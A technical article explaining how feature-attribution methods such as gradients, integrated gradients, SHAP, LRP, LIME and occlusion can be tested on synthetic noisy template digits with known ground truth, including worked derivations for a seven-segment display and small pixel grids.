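# Testing feature-attribution methods on noisy template digits with known ground truth

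## What a template benchmark tests

A feature-attribution method takes a trained classifier and one of its inputs, and gives each feature of that input a score meant to measure how much it contributed to the classifier's output. For images, the features are pixels, and users normally view the scores as a heatmap. A template benchmark tests such methods on artificial images. Its designer chooses a noise-free pattern of on and off pixels, called a template, for each class, corrupts copies of the templates with a known kind of noise, trains a classifier on the copies, and compares the heatmaps with an answer worked out from the templates. Digits suit the purpose because they are small and familiar, and because a standard collection of real ones exists. Yann LeCun and colleagues published this collection, MNIST, in 1998. It contains 70,000 grey-scale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28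 pixels.

### One digit, two heatmaps

Suppose a network classifies an MNIST image as a 3 rather than an 8, and we want to know why. One attribution method highlights the ink of the 3, while another highlights the blank areas on the left where strokes would close the two loops of an 8. Both maps look reasonable, but they barely overlap.

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use attribution methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Experiments on real images do not easily settle such disagreements. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, reported that every empirical test they could think of failed to separate faults in the method from faults in the network or artefacts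 of altering the picture. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) attributes the difficulty to the data, saying that the correct map for a real image is ill-defined because it depends on the network, which may have learned shortcuts that no person would think of.

The remedy is to build the data instead of collecting them. Amiri, Weber and colleagues, in *Data Representing Ground-Truth Explanations to Evaluate XAI Methods*, set out the procedure for tables of numbers: generate data from a rule that fixes the right explanations, train a network, run the attribution method on it, and measure how far the output lies from the rule. They explained only inputs that the network had classified correctly, so that the network's mistakes would not count against the method. With digits, the template takes the place of the rule. (The oldest data of this kind use the seven bars of a calculator display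 in place of pixels.) A grid of fifteen pixels is enough to show the idea:

```
   8           3
 # # #       # # #
 # . #       . . #
 # # #       # # #
 # . #       . . #
 # # #       # # #
```

The templates differ only in the left-hand pixels of the second and fourth rows. These two gap pixels are on in the 8 and off in the 3. A network learns to tell noisy 8s from noisy 3s, where bit-flip noise inverts each pixel independently with a probability ε of, say, 0.1. A good attribution method should assign some relevance to the gap pixels.

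### The attribution methods

The same few methods recur in these tests. In the formulas below, f(x) is the output to explain (here the network's score for 8 minus its score for 3), xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i, and aᵢ is that pixel's attribution.

The simplest is the **gradient**, the rate at which the output changes with the pixel's brightness:

aᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ

Saliency maps use its absolute value. As Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, remark, that erases the difference between evidence for a class and evidence against it. **Gradient times input** keeps the sign and multiplies by the brightness:

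aᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

Both look only at the immediate neighbourhood of the image, and a network can be flat there. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers by zero. As x goes from 0 to 2 the output rises from 0 to 1, yet the gradient at 2 is zero, so x gets no credit for the rise. Their own method, **integrated gradients**, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline x′, often an all-black image, to the actual image:

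aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

These attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property known as completeness.

**Occlusion** needs no gradients. It replaces a pixel by some value r, usually zero, and records the drop in output:

aᵢ = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ replaced by r)

One can also cover a whole patch at a time, and Ancona and colleagues show that the patch size changes the map considerably.

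Removing one pixel from an otherwise complete image may have little effect if another pixel carries the same information. **Shapley values**, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players, deal with this by averaging a pixel's effect over every possible set S of other pixels already present. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the method called SHAP on them:

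aᵢ = Σ over S not containing i of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here d is the number of pixels and v(S) is the expected output when only the pixels in S are known. Fifteen pixels have 32,768 subsets and an MNIST image has 2⁷⁸⁴, so software estimates the sum from a sample. The value of v(S) depends on how the absent pixels are filled in. They can take values that are typical given the pixels present, or values drawn without regard to them. According to Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, the two versions agree only when the features are independent. The pixels of template digits are not independent, since the class sets many of them at once. Synthetic data help with the computation because a known distribution allows exact conditional averages, while real data allow only approximations, as Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021) point out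 in *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*.

**Layer-wise relevance propagation** (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced, starts from the output and hands it back through the network, one layer at a time. Each unit i receives a share of the relevance R of every unit j that it feeds, in proportion to its contribution zᵢⱼ (activation times weight) to that unit:

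Rᵢ = Σⱼ [ zᵢⱼ / (Σₖ zₖⱼ + δ · sign(Σₖ zₖⱼ)) ] · Rⱼ

The relevance that reaches pixel i is its attribution. The small constant δ prevents division by zero. The literature writes it as ε, which gives the ε-rule its name, but here ε already stands for the flip probability. Ancona and colleagues proved that this rule gives the same map as gradient times input on networks whose only nonlinearity is the ReLU, provided the denominator includes the unit's bias.

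The last method, **LIME**, comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?* It switches random parts of the image off, records the outputs, and fits a linear model g(z) = a₀ + Σ aᵢzᵢ to them, where zᵢ is 1 if part i is on and 0 if it is off. The fit minimises

Σ over samples z of π(z) · [ f(image for z) − g(z) ]² + Ω(g)

with weights π that favour samples close to the original and a penalty Ω on complicated models. For images the parts are superpixels, small contiguous regions, and in the description by Lundberg and Lee a region that is off takes the average colour of its neighbours. All the pixels of a region therefore share one score, which matters on a digit whose decisive feature may be a pixel or two wide.

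Much of the disagreement among these methods already appears with a linear classifier, f(x) = Σ wᵢxᵢ + b. The gradient is wᵢ for every image. The other methods all give wᵢ(xᵢ − r) and differ only in the reference value r. For gradient times input and LRP, r is zero. For integrated gradients it is the baseline, and for occlusion it is the replacement value, as it is for LIME if every pixel is its own region and the penalty is negligible. For SHAP, when it treats pixels as independent, r is the pixel's average brightness. In a clean 3, the gap pixels are dark, and their darkness is the only thing that makes the image a 3 rather than an 8. With r = 0 these pixels each receive zero, while with r = ½ they each receive −w/2, which is evidence against 8. The two heatmaps in the opening example could therefore both come from correct software applied to the same network.

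Attribution methods can disagree even when they use the same baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function min(x₁, x₂) at the point (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0). Integrated gradients assigns the whole change to x₁, the smaller input, while Shapley values split it evenly, and they concede that preferring either answer seems somewhat subjective. Sarpong and Commey conclude more generally that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and ask researchers to report those assumptions along with the map. A benchmark's answer key also contains assumptions about what "contributed" means.

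### Four things called ground truth

For the 8 and the 3 above, at least four different keys are in use or could be.

An answer key that marks every lit pixel in the template includes pixels that do nothing to separate the two classes. For the 8, it marks thirteen of the fifteen pixels, but eleven of those are also lit in the 3. A designer might choose this key because it is the easiest to draw and matches what a person would point at if asked where the digit is.

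If the key includes only the discriminative pixels, those on which the two templates differ, it contains just the two gap pixels. This key depends on which digit the 8 is compared with. Against a 0, the only discriminative pixel of the same 8 is the one in the centre. For a classifier with ten classes, "the pixels that make this an 8" therefore has no meaning without a specified alternative.

A finer key gives each pixel its log-odds evidence,

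eᵢ = log [ P(xᵢ | 8) / P(xᵢ | 3) ]

Under bit-flip noise, a shared pixel gives zero evidence for 8 over 3. A gap pixel gives +log((1 − ε)/ε) if it is lit and −log((1 − ε)/ε) if it is dark, or ±2.2 for ε = 0.1. Because the flips are independent, the evidence for the whole image is the sum over pixels. This key of per-pixel log-odds is signed and depends on the actual image rather than the template. If noise lights one gap pixel of a 3, a mask of discriminative pixels does not change, but the log-odds at that pixel switch from favouring 3 to favouring 8 and cancel the evidence from the other gap pixel.

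The Bayes-optimal classifier, which has the lowest possible error on these data, depends only on this sum. Written as a linear function, it has a weight of 2 × 2.2 = 4.4 on each gap pixel and zero elsewhere. With equally many 8s and 3s, the average brightness of a gap pixel is ½, so SHAP with independent pixels returns 4.4 × (xᵢ − ½), which is exactly the log-odds evidence. Gradient times input returns 4.4 for a lit gap pixel and 0 for a dark one. A benchmark that uses the log-odds key therefore favors a reference value of ½ over the 0 implicit in gradient times input.

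The keys so far describe the data. The fourth describes the network, marking the pixels that the trained classifier actually uses. In *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain*, Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2024) call these two kinds of attribution data-centric and model-centric. They note that a network can often predict well from only some of the informative features, or pick up uninformative ones by overfitting. In the fifteen-pixel digits, a network that reads only the upper gap pixel is right 90% of the time. The Bayes-optimal classifier reads both gap pixels and is also right 90% of the time: both pixels are correct in 81% of images, and in the 18% where they contradict each other it can only guess, which adds 9%. Training usually rewards confidence as well as accuracy, which favours using both pixels, but test accuracy cannot show whether the network does. If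 it reads only one, a perfectly faithful map will mark only that pixel, and scoring against the discriminative key will count the other as a miss.

The test is ultimately meant to compare attributions with the fourth key, since an attribution is a claim about a classifier. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) explicitly choose this key in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, and *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) likewise treats correctness as accuracy about the model's reasoning. The other three keys are used as substitutes because a designer can write them down before any network exists, but they are only as good as the match between the network and the design. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) warn in *XAI-Units* that an imperfectly trained network is not guaranteed to match, and they mostly set the weights by hand instead. Miró-Nicolau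 and colleagues remove one part of the figure at a time and treat the change in the trained network's output as that part's true importance, which they can measure even if the network is inaccurate. However, their formula is the occlusion formula applied to whole parts, so occlusion with the same parts and the same replacement would get a perfect score by construction.

Not everyone agrees that the network should determine which attributions are correct. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) holds that a useful method must mark a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the label. This requirement concerns the data, and it conflicts with the fourth key whenever a network relies on a suppressor variable, a pixel unrelated to the class that helps to cancel noise in other pixels. Liu and colleagues choose between the two standards by purpose. Explaining why a model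 refused a loan calls for an attribution true to the model, while finding which genes drive a drug response calls for one true to the data. The choice also affects how methods compute attributions. If SHAP fills in absent pixels according to those present, it credits the lower gap pixel even for the network that ignores it, because the two gap pixels are correlated. That credit is an error if the aim is to judge whether a method describes a classifier correctly.

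### Scoring a map against a mask

When the key is a mask M, a set of pixels that count as right, three scores are common. Precision among the top k pixels takes the k highest-scoring pixels and asks what fraction lies in the mask:

precision at k = |top k ∩ M| / k

Krishna and colleagues use the same formula to measure agreement between two attribution maps. Here the mask replaces the second map. If k is larger than the number of pixels in the mask, even a perfect map cannot score 1.

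The area under the ROC curve (AUC) does without a cut-off. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen mask pixel has a higher score than a randomly chosen pixel outside the mask, with ties counting one half. The third score, the share of attribution inside the mask, uses the sizes of the scores as well as their order:

share = Σ over i in M of |aᵢ| / Σ over all i of |aᵢ|

Taking absolute values is a convention, and a designer who wants only evidence for the class would drop the negative scores first. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, and 24 said that the numerical values from different methods are not directly comparable. This is a reason to trust the two rank-based scores more when comparing methods.

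These scores are hard to interpret without the value a random map would get. If every pixel's score comes independently from the same distribution, the expected AUC is ½ for any mask. Expected precision and expected share both equal |M|/d, the fraction of the image the mask covers. For the 8, that is 13/15, or 0.87, for the lit pixels and 2/15, or 0.13, for the gap pixels. A precision of 0.8 is therefore worse than chance for the lit pixels but very good for the gap pixels. On a canvas the size of an MNIST image, a 40-pixel mask gives a chance value of about 0.05. A log-odds key has no mask, so the natural score is the correlation between the map and the evidence, which averages zero for a random map. Scores on single images are also noisy. On the small grid, about a quarter of all random maps place at least one gap pixel in their top two. Gevaert and colleagues handle this by including a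 random map as a pseudo-method and testing whether each real method beats it over many images.

A random map is a weak baseline, however. A copy of the input image used as a heatmap also ignores the classifier, yet on a clean 8 scored against the lit-pixel key, it gets a perfect 1 on the AUC, the share and precision at thirteen. On a clean 3 scored against the gap pixels, the same copy gets an AUC of 1/13, or 0.08, far below chance, because those pixels are dark.

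## The seven-segment display with flipped segments

The oldest template digits have only seven pixels. Leo Breiman, Jerome Friedman, Richard Olshen and Charles Stone used them as an example in their 1984 book *Classification and Regression Trees*. Each image shows one digit on a calculator display, whose seven bars are either lit or dark, and the classifier has to name the digit. Bit-flip noise makes this difficult by inverting each bar with a probability of 10%. The UCI Machine Learning Repository entry for these data, *LED Display Domain* (Breiman, Friedman and colleagues, 1988), provides two C programs that can generate any number of images, rather than a fixed set. It lists the accuracy of the best possible classifier as 74%.

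Researchers first used the display to compare learning algorithms. The *Led dataset* page in Delve, a data collection at the University of Toronto, lists Quinlan's 1987 work on simplifying decision trees and Tan and Eshelman's 1988 work on weighted networks.

### The templates and the 17 extra inputs

The segments run from top to bottom:

```
   -x1-
 x2    x3
   -x4-
 x5    x6
   -x7-
```

The ten templates below follow Louppe's *Understanding Random Forests* (2014). Each column is one digit, with 1 for a lit segment and 0 for a dark one.

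| Segment | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ (top) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ (upper left) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x₃ (upper right) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₄ (middle) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x₅ (lower left) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| x₆ (lower right) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
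| x₇ (bottom) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Seven pairs of digits differ in a single segment: 0 and 8, 1 and 7, 3 and 9, 5 and 6, 5 and 9, 6 and 8, and 8 and 9. Flipping that segment turns one digit into the other, and no classifier can then tell whether a flip occurred. Only 0.9⁷, or 48%, of the images have no flipped segments, so such confusions are common.

*LED display domain + 17 irrelevant attributes* (1988) describes a harder version with 17 extra inputs, each set to 0 or 1 at random. These contain no information about the digit, so the best possible accuracy is still 74%, but the learner must also learn which inputs to ignore. With 200 training images and 5,000 test images, the book's decision-tree algorithm, CART, reached 70%, while a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training image, reached only 41%. Aha and Kibler's NTgrowth+,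 another instance-based algorithm, reached 70.7% with 700 training images and 71.5% with 1,000.

The 41% arises because the random inputs obscure the differences between digits. Two noisy copies of the same digit differ on average in 1.3 of the seven segments, while a noisy 8 and a noisy 9 differ in 1.9. The nearest-neighbour rule relies on this gap of about 0.6, but the 17 random inputs add 8.5 differences on average, with a standard deviation of 2. A decision tree tests one input at a time, so most of the random inputs don't affect its decisions.

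Unlike the seven real segments, the extra inputs have a correct attribution score of zero for every digit and every rival. In a random map, an average of 7/24, or 29%, of the top seven scores fall on real segments, while in a good map of a good classifier, nearly all of the non-zero scores should fall there. However, a network trained on only 200 images may have learned to use some of the random inputs by chance.

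### The Bayes-optimal classifier

Because the noise is so simple, the best classifier can be worked out by hand. Let mₖ be the number of segments in which an image x differs from the template of digit k. Each of these mismatches needed a flip, with probability ε, and each of the other 7 − mₖ segments needed no flip, with probability 1 − ε. Therefore

P(x | k) = ε^mₖ · (1 − ε)^(7 − mₖ) = (1 − ε)⁷ · (ε/(1 − ε))^mₖ

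The factor (1 − ε)⁷ is the same for all ten digits, and the digits are equally frequent, so both drop out of Bayes' rule:

P(k | x) ∝ (ε/(1 − ε))^mₖ = exp(−L · mₖ), where L = ln((1 − ε)/ε)

Each mismatch with a template lowers that digit's log-probability by L. At ε = 0.1, L is ln 9 ≈ 2.2, so each mismatch makes the digit nine times less probable. The best guess is the digit with the fewest mismatches.

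This also gives the 74%. There are 2⁷ = 128 possible images. Ten of them are templates, 43 are one flip away from the nearest template, 54 are two flips away, 20 are three flips away, and one is four flips away. (The last has only the two left-hand verticals lit, like a 1 on the wrong side of the display.) The best classifier is right whenever the image really came from the template it picks, so its accuracy is

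(1/10) · [10 · 0.9⁷ + 43 · 0.9⁶ · 0.1 + 54 · 0.9⁵ · 0.1² + 20 · 0.9⁴ · 0.1³ + 0.9³ · 0.1⁴] = 0.740

The first term alone contributes 0.478 and the second 0.229.

The classifier is also linear. A lit segment is a mismatch if the template has it dark, and a dark segment is a mismatch if the template has it lit. We can therefore write the score −L · mₖ as

sₖ(x) = Σᵢ wₖᵢxᵢ + bₖ

where wₖᵢ is +L if segment i is lit in template k and −L if it is dark, and bₖ is −L times the number of lit segments in the template. A softmax, the standard last step of a classification network, turns scores into probabilities by computing exp(sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ). Applied to these scores it returns P(k | x) exactly. One linear layer with 70 weights and 10 biases is therefore the best possible classifier, and no hidden layer can improve on it. One can write the 80 numbers down directly, as some later benchmarks do with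 their own networks, or obtain them by training, since the true probabilities minimise the usual cross-entropy loss.

This limits what the display can test. As the fifteen-pixel example showed, most attribution methods differ only in their reference value when the function is linear. Testing on a linear classifier will not reveal whether a method handles interactions between pixels badly. A deeper network may learn a nonlinear function on the same data, but the task does not require one.

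The softmax also affects which output one should explain. Adding the same amount to all ten scores leaves every probability unchanged. We could therefore subtract the weights and bias of the 8 from those of every digit without changing the classifier's predictions or confidence, but the score for 8 and its gradient would then be zero for all images. A heatmap of the score for 8 alone thus depends on an arbitrary choice of parameters, while a heatmap of the difference between two scores does not, because that difference equals the log-odds between the two digits.

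### Which segment makes it an 8

Take a clean 8, with all seven segments lit, at ε = 0.1. The digits 0, 6 and 9 each mismatch it in one segment, 2, 3 and 5 in two, 4 in three, 7 in four and 1 in five. The probability of an 8 is therefore

1 / (1 + 3/9 + 3/9² + 1/9³ + 1/9⁴ + 1/9⁵) = 0.73

The digits 0, 6 and 9 get 0.08 each, and the other six digits share less than 0.03. So even on a flawless image, the best classifier assigns a probability of more than a quarter to the image being some other digit with flipped segments.

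The table below shows how much each lit segment contributes. Each middle column gives the log-odds evidence for 8 over one rival digit. The last column gives the drop in the probability of 8 from switching the segment off, which is what occlusion computes when that probability is the output being explained.

| Segment | 8 over 0 | 8 over 6 | 8 over 9 | Fall in P(8) when off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
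| x₁ (top) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| x₂ (upper left) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.43 |
| x₃ (upper right) | 0 | 2.2 | 0 | 0.64 |
| x₄ (middle) | 2.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.63 |
| x₅ (lower left) | 0 | 0 | 2.2 | 0.65 |
| x₆ (lower right) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| x₇ (bottom) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.06 |

A different segment separates the 8 from each of its three closest rivals, and in each case the other six don't matter. A designer who wants one answer key for "why is this an 8" has to combine the rivals, and the last column shows one way to do so. It gives x₂ substantial credit even though x₂ doesn't separate the 8 from any of these rivals. Without x₂, the image is one flip away from a 2, a 3 and an 8 alike, so the 8 loses most of its lead. The top and bottom bars hardly matter, because no other digit looks like an 8 with one of them missing. These drops in probability add up to 2.8, more than the original probability of 0.73,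 because the probability, unlike the scores, is not linear.

Suppose noise switches off x₅ in an 8. The result is identical to a clean 9, and the best classifier classifies it as a 9 with a probability of 0.73. The generating program still labels it 8. An answer key based on the label would therefore treat evidence for an 8 as correct, but the log-odds at x₅ correctly favour 9, and a faithful map should show this. Amiri and colleagues avoided such cases by explaining only correctly classified inputs. Here that rule would discard at least 26% of the data, and it is unnecessary if the answer key is based on the image instead of the label.

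### Importance over the whole data set

Louppe used the display without noise to check a theory about random forests, which are large collections of decision trees. Each tree sorts images by testing one feature after another. Practitioners commonly rank features by their mean decrease of impurity. To calculate it, one records how much each test of a feature reduces the uncertainty about the class, weights this reduction by the share of images that reach that point in the tree, and adds up the results for each feature. The method began as a heuristic, and Louppe wanted to know what it actually measures.

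The theory starts with totally randomized trees, which pick the next feature at random without looking at the class. Such trees meet each segment j after every possible set B of other segments, with frequencies that depend only on counting. With infinitely many trees and unlimited data, the importance of a segment is therefore

Imp(xⱼ) = Σ over k = 0 … 6 of [ 1 / (C(7, k) · (7 − k)) ] · Σ over sets B of size k of I(xⱼ; Y | B)

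Here Y is the digit and C(7, k) is the number of ways to choose k segments from seven. The conditional mutual information I(xⱼ; Y | B) is the average number of bits that xⱼ adds about the digit for someone who already knows the segments in B.

On most data sets nobody can compute this sum exactly, because the true probabilities are unknown. On the display, the table of templates is the full distribution, so a training set with one clean image per digit is equivalent to an infinite sample. Louppe computed the sum and compared it with the results from 10,000 totally randomized trees. He then repeated the experiment with trees that draw K segments at random at each step and test the most informative one. Totally randomized trees have K = 1, while at K = 7 only ties are broken at random.

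| Segment | Formula | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 3 | K = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.412 | 0.414 | 0.362 | 0.327 | 0.306 |
| x₂ | 0.581 | 0.583 | 0.663 | 0.715 | 0.799 |
| x₃ | 0.531 | 0.532 | 0.512 | 0.496 | 0.475 |
| x₄ | 0.542 | 0.543 | 0.525 | 0.484 | 0.412 |
| x₅ | 0.656 | 0.658 | 0.731 | 0.778 | 0.835 |
| x₆ | 0.225 | 0.221 | 0.140 | 0.126 | 0.120 |
| x₇ | 0.372 | 0.368 | 0.385 | 0.392 | 0.372 |

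The simulated values at K = 1 are within 0.004 of the formula, and every column adds up to log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits, the information needed to identify one of ten digits. As K grows, the values move away from the formula and the ranking changes. The bottom bar x₇ overtakes the top bar x₁ at K = 2, and the upper right x₃ overtakes the middle bar x₄ at K = 3.

Louppe attributes the drift to masking. At K = 7 every tree splits first on x₂ or x₅, because each divides the ten digits six to four and so yields 0.97 bits. The next best, x₄ and x₇, divide them seven to three and yield 0.88 bits, so no tree splits on them first. Their importance reflects only what they add to x₂ or x₅. In Louppe's extreme example, one feature determines the class and another is a slightly noisy copy of it. Totally randomized trees give the two nearly equal importance, while trees that always split on the better of the two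 give the copy zero. Both results correctly describe how the trees behave, but only the first shows that the copy is informative.

Redundancy also explains the low rank of x₇. On its own, x₇ carries as much information about the digit as x₄, but x₁ to x₅ already identify every clean digit, so x₆ and x₇ then add nothing. Louppe derives a related result for exact copies. Adding a duplicate of one segment to the seven inputs multiplies each term of that segment's importance by (7 − k)/8, where k is the number of other original segments already known. The factor falls from 7/8 when none are known to 1/8 when all six are. In an ordinary image, many pixels belong to the same stroke, so this sharing of importance affects every pixel.

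*Context-dependent feature analysis with random forests* (Sutera, Louppe and colleagues, 2016) changes the display in a way that shows how much a feature's importance depends on the other features. It leaves the segments alone in half of the data and makes x₅, x₆ and x₇ irrelevant to the digit in the other half. It also adds an eighth input that is irrelevant throughout. In the altered half, the formula correctly gives exactly zero for x₅, x₆, x₇ and the eighth input. But the importance of x₂ rises from 0.58 to 0.81 and that of x₄ from 0.54 to 0.73, although neither segment was altered, because they now provide information that x₅, x₆ and x₇ used to provide as well.

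The weights in the formula are those of the Shapley value. *From global to local MDI variable importances for random forests* (Sutera, Louppe and colleagues, 2021) proves that, for totally randomized trees, a segment's importance is its Shapley value in a game where the payoff of a set of segments is the information it provides about the digit. The formula divides information about the digit, measured over the whole data set, among the segments, whereas SHAP divides a classifier's output for one image.

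The same paper also defines a local version of the importance for one image, which follows the image down each tree and records the change in uncertainty at every step. Averaging the local scores over the training images gives the global importance. Local scores can be negative, because uncertainty about the class can rise from one step to the next. This cannot happen on the clean display, where each new segment can only rule out some of the equally likely digits.

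Global and local importance can differ widely, as they do for the lower right segment x₆. Its global importance is the lowest of any segment, at 0.225 bits, because nine of the ten digits light it. Only the 2 leaves it dark, so in a clean image a dark x₆ is enough to identify the digit. The local formula gives x₆ a score of 1.44 bits out of 3.32 for a clean 2, but an average of only 0.09 bits for the other nine digits. Anyone who used Louppe's table as an answer key for single images would therefore mark a correct map of a 2 as wrong. The local formula still measures information about the class, not the contribution to a particular classifier's output, so it belongs with the data-centric keys.

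### Auditing a network on all 128 inputs

The display may be most useful for attribution research because one can fully describe a trained network's behaviour on binary inputs by listing its ten scores for each of the 128 possible images. The noise model gives the probability of every image, so one can also compute the network's accuracy exactly, without a test set, and compare its predicted probabilities with those of the Bayes-optimal classifier on each image.

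Comparing pairs of images directly determines the fourth kind of ground truth, what the classifier actually uses. For each segment i, the 128 images form 64 pairs that differ only in that segment, and the test measures how much the log-odds between two digits change within each pair. In the Bayes-optimal classifier, the change is 2L = 4.4 in every pair if the two digits' templates differ at segment i, and zero if they do not. If the network ignores the segment, the change is zero in every pair. If the change varies from pair to pair, the network has learned an interaction that the task does not require.

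Comparing predictions cannot replace such an audit. In *Interpreting Random Forests*, Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026) compare 12 ways to replace a random forest with a simpler model and warn that the simpler model may closely reproduce the forest's predictions while relying on different variables. On the clean display, a classifier that reads only x₁ to x₅ can agree on all ten templates with one that reads all seven segments. Their predictions can then differ only on images with flipped segments.

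Some of those images are very rare. At ε = 0.1, the display with only the two left-hand verticals lit appears about three times in 100,000 images, so a network trained on a thousand images has almost certainly never seen it. Attribution methods still run the network on such images when they remove segments. The resulting scores may depend on how the network extrapolates, and an audit shows where they do.

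It also shows whether a baseline is neutral. The all-dark display, the usual baseline for integrated gradients, is two flips away from a 1 and further from every other digit. The Bayes-optimal classifier assigns it a 0.89 probability of being a 1. An attribution measured from this baseline therefore explains why the image is an 8 rather than a dark display that the classifier classifies as a 1.

Exact Shapley values can also be computed. For one image, each subset S of known segments leaves 7 − |S| segments to fill in, which can be done in 2^(7 − |S|) ways. Over all 128 subsets, this makes 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations, which a computer can enumerate almost instantly. Any difference between these values and the output of SHAP software is then an error caused by the software's sampling or its assumptions about the absent segments.

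Even exact values require some care with ten digits. In the fifteen-pixel example with two classes, SHAP with independent pixels returned exactly the log-odds evidence, because the average brightness of each discriminative pixel was ½. On the display, the average runs over all ten digits. The lower left segment x₅ is lit in four templates out of ten, so after noise its average is 0.42, while the averages of x₄ and x₃ are 0.66 and 0.74. For a clean 8, SHAP then gives

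- x₄ a score of 4.4 × (1 − 0.66) = 1.5 against 0
- x₃ a score of 4.4 × (1 − 0.74) = 1.1 against 6
- x₅ a score of 4.4 × (1 − 0.42) = 2.5 against 9

The evidence is 2.2 in all three cases. Recovering it requires averaging over images of only the two digits being compared. If SHAP fills in the absent segments based on those present, correlated segments also receive credit, as the lower gap pixel did earlier. In noisy images, a lit x₂ raises the probability that x₅ is lit from 0.42 to 0.49, so SHAP gives x₂ some credit for distinguishing 8 from 9 when it adds x₂ first.

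Enumeration is still possible for the version with 17 irrelevant inputs, which has 2²⁴ (about 17 million) images. It is not possible on larger pixel grids, or when pixel brightness varies continuously, because there are then infinitely many possible inputs.

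## Pixel digits with flips and intensity noise, built step by step

Noise on the seven-segment display only switches bars between lit and dark. Scanned digits also vary in brightness, so the next step is a small pixel grid with both bit-flip noise and intensity noise. No published digit benchmark appears to combine the two, so the generator below is built from published parts. The figures for it are calculations, not experimental results.

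The flip step, which replaces a pixel value P with 1 − P with probability ξ, comes from *Nonnegative matrix factorization and the principle of the common cause* (Khalafyan, Allahverdyan and Hovhannisyan, 2025). They apply it to 256 black-and-white stick figures on a 13 × 13 grid, each with a backbone and four limbs that can each take one of four positions, to test how well an image-decomposition method withstands noise. The brightness step has a precedent in *Single Pixel Image Classification using an Ultrafast Digital Light Projector* (2026), which adds independent Gaussian noise to every pixel of a binarized MNIST digit.

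Two robustness studies come close to combining pixel flips with intensity noise. *Mapper Based Classifier* (2019) defines separate tests on 28 × 28 images for Gaussian noise and salt-and-pepper noise, which sets random pixels to black or white. *The Misclassification Likelihood Matrix* (2024) applies twelve perturbations to MNIST digits at ten strengths, also one at a time. These include Gaussian noise, impulse noise (much the same as salt-and-pepper) and brightness changes. The strongest brightness change cuts accuracy from 0.99 to 0.50. Among attribution benchmarks, *ChaosMining* (2024) treats the noise condition as a design factor, like the model and the attribution method, for data from symbolic functions, vision and audio.

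### The generator

The example still uses the 3 × 5 templates of the 8 and the 3. They differ only in the two gap pixels, which are lit in the 8 and dark in the 3.

1. Draw the class y, either 3 or 8, with equal probability.
2. Copy the template of that class, which gives fifteen bits tᵢ.
3. Flip each bit independently with probability ε and call the result bᵢ.
4. Map the bits to brightness, with 0 for dark and 1 for lit.
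5. Add noise of width σ to each pixel: xᵢ = bᵢ + σnᵢ, where every nᵢ is a separate draw from the standard normal distribution.
6. Optionally, draw one gain g for the whole image and multiply all fifteen pixels by it.
7. Store the image and its label, together with the flips and the gain.
8. Train a network on these images with the cross-entropy loss, and compare its log-odds on fresh images with the exact log-odds.
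9. Run each attribution method on the network's log-odds for 8 over 3.
10. Score the maps against the evidence of each pixel, and score a random map and a copy of the input image in the same way.

Standard software can produce a lower flip rate in step 3 than the one set. Salt-and-pepper noise overwrites some pixels with black or white, and in a binary image about half of them already have the new value. A setting of 0.1 therefore gives a flip rate of ε = 0.05.

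Step 5 leaves values below 0 and above 1 unclipped. Many programs clip them, and *Mapper Based Classifier* specifies clipping. Clipping would set half of all pixels to exactly 0 or 1, and the evidence formula derived below would not hold for those pixels.

The order of steps 5 and 6 matters too. Applying the gain after the noise scales both signal and noise, so a dim image is as easy to classify as a bright one if the gain is known. If the gain comes first, it scales only the signal, which makes dim images harder to classify.

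### A clean 3 and an empty heatmap

It helps to leave out the intensity noise at first. With flips alone, the derivation for the seven-segment display carries over, and the Bayes-optimal log-odds for 8 over 3 at ε = 0.1 are

f(x) = 4.39 · (x₁ + x₂ − 1)

where x₁ and x₂ are the gap pixels and the other thirteen have zero weight. For a clean 3 both gap pixels are 0, so f is −4.39. These are odds of 81 to 1 in favour of 3, or a probability of 98.8%.

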